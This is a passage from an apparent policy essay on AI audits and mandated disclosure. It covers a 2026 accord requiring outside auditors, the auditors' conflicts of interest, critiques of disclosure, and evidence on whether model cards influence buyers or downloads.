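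Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the federal government that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and set up internal safety teams, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 3 December 2026). The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments.

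This could be a large improvement on self-reporting, but the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027. Until then, each auditor may have to work out with its client what counts as adequate. If the companies also choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who reports serious problems may lose a client. Financial auditors face the same conflict, and their profession has standards, licences and penalties to limit it.

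The auditors would help Company D only if D used one of these companies' models and could see at least a summary of the findings. The hospital also couldn't learn from an audit of a company's internal controls how often the triage assistant misses a heart attack.

### Does anyone use the records?

Better records would achieve little if nobody used them. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), by the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, is the best-known case against compulsory disclosure. It examines documents such as loan terms, privacy notices and medical consent forms. Disclosure works only if lawmakers ask for the right information, companies present it properly, and people notice it, read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that at least one of these steps usually fails.

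They doubt that better drafting can solve the problem. A full explanation of a complicated decision is too long to read, while a short one leaves out things that matter. Even a good document competes for attention with all the others people receive. Lawmakers still like disclosure because it seems cheap and is easier to pass than a rule about the product itself. In the hospital's case, they might require D to publish its error rate instead of setting a maximum.

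Chae and colleagues reply that model cards are for technically skilled readers, but this answers only part of the objection. An engineer at D can understand a confidence interval but may not have time to look for it. At three minutes a page, the 319-page Fable 5 card would take about 16 hours to read, and D might want to compare three or four models.

A few expert readers can serve many others. Bloggers summarise system cards, Free Systems has turned 28 of them into trading cards so they are easier to compare, and a watchdog group used OpenAI's published framework to accuse it of breaking its promises. Few patients could have done this themselves. Accident investigators can also use records that no customer has read.

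There is only indirect evidence on whether buyers lead developers to disclose more. In the Transparency Index, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of the model's risks. IBM advertises its models' safety and governance to such customers. However, four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

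Evidence on whether better documentation attracts downloads is mixed. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular Hugging Face models that had sparse cards or none. Adding the cards was moderately associated with more weekly downloads. But Chae and colleagues found almost no link between downloads and the amount of safety wording. Most downloads in 2025 also went to models without disclosed training data. A longer card may attract people simply because it explains how to run the model.

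None of these studies observed an engineer or a purchasing officer making a decision. The American experiment with detailed records for health software came closest, but the agency in charge knew of no public evidence that anyone had opened the records. Researchers could learn more by giving hospital buyers the same two products with different records, one of which discloses a serious fault, and counting how many buyers change their choice.
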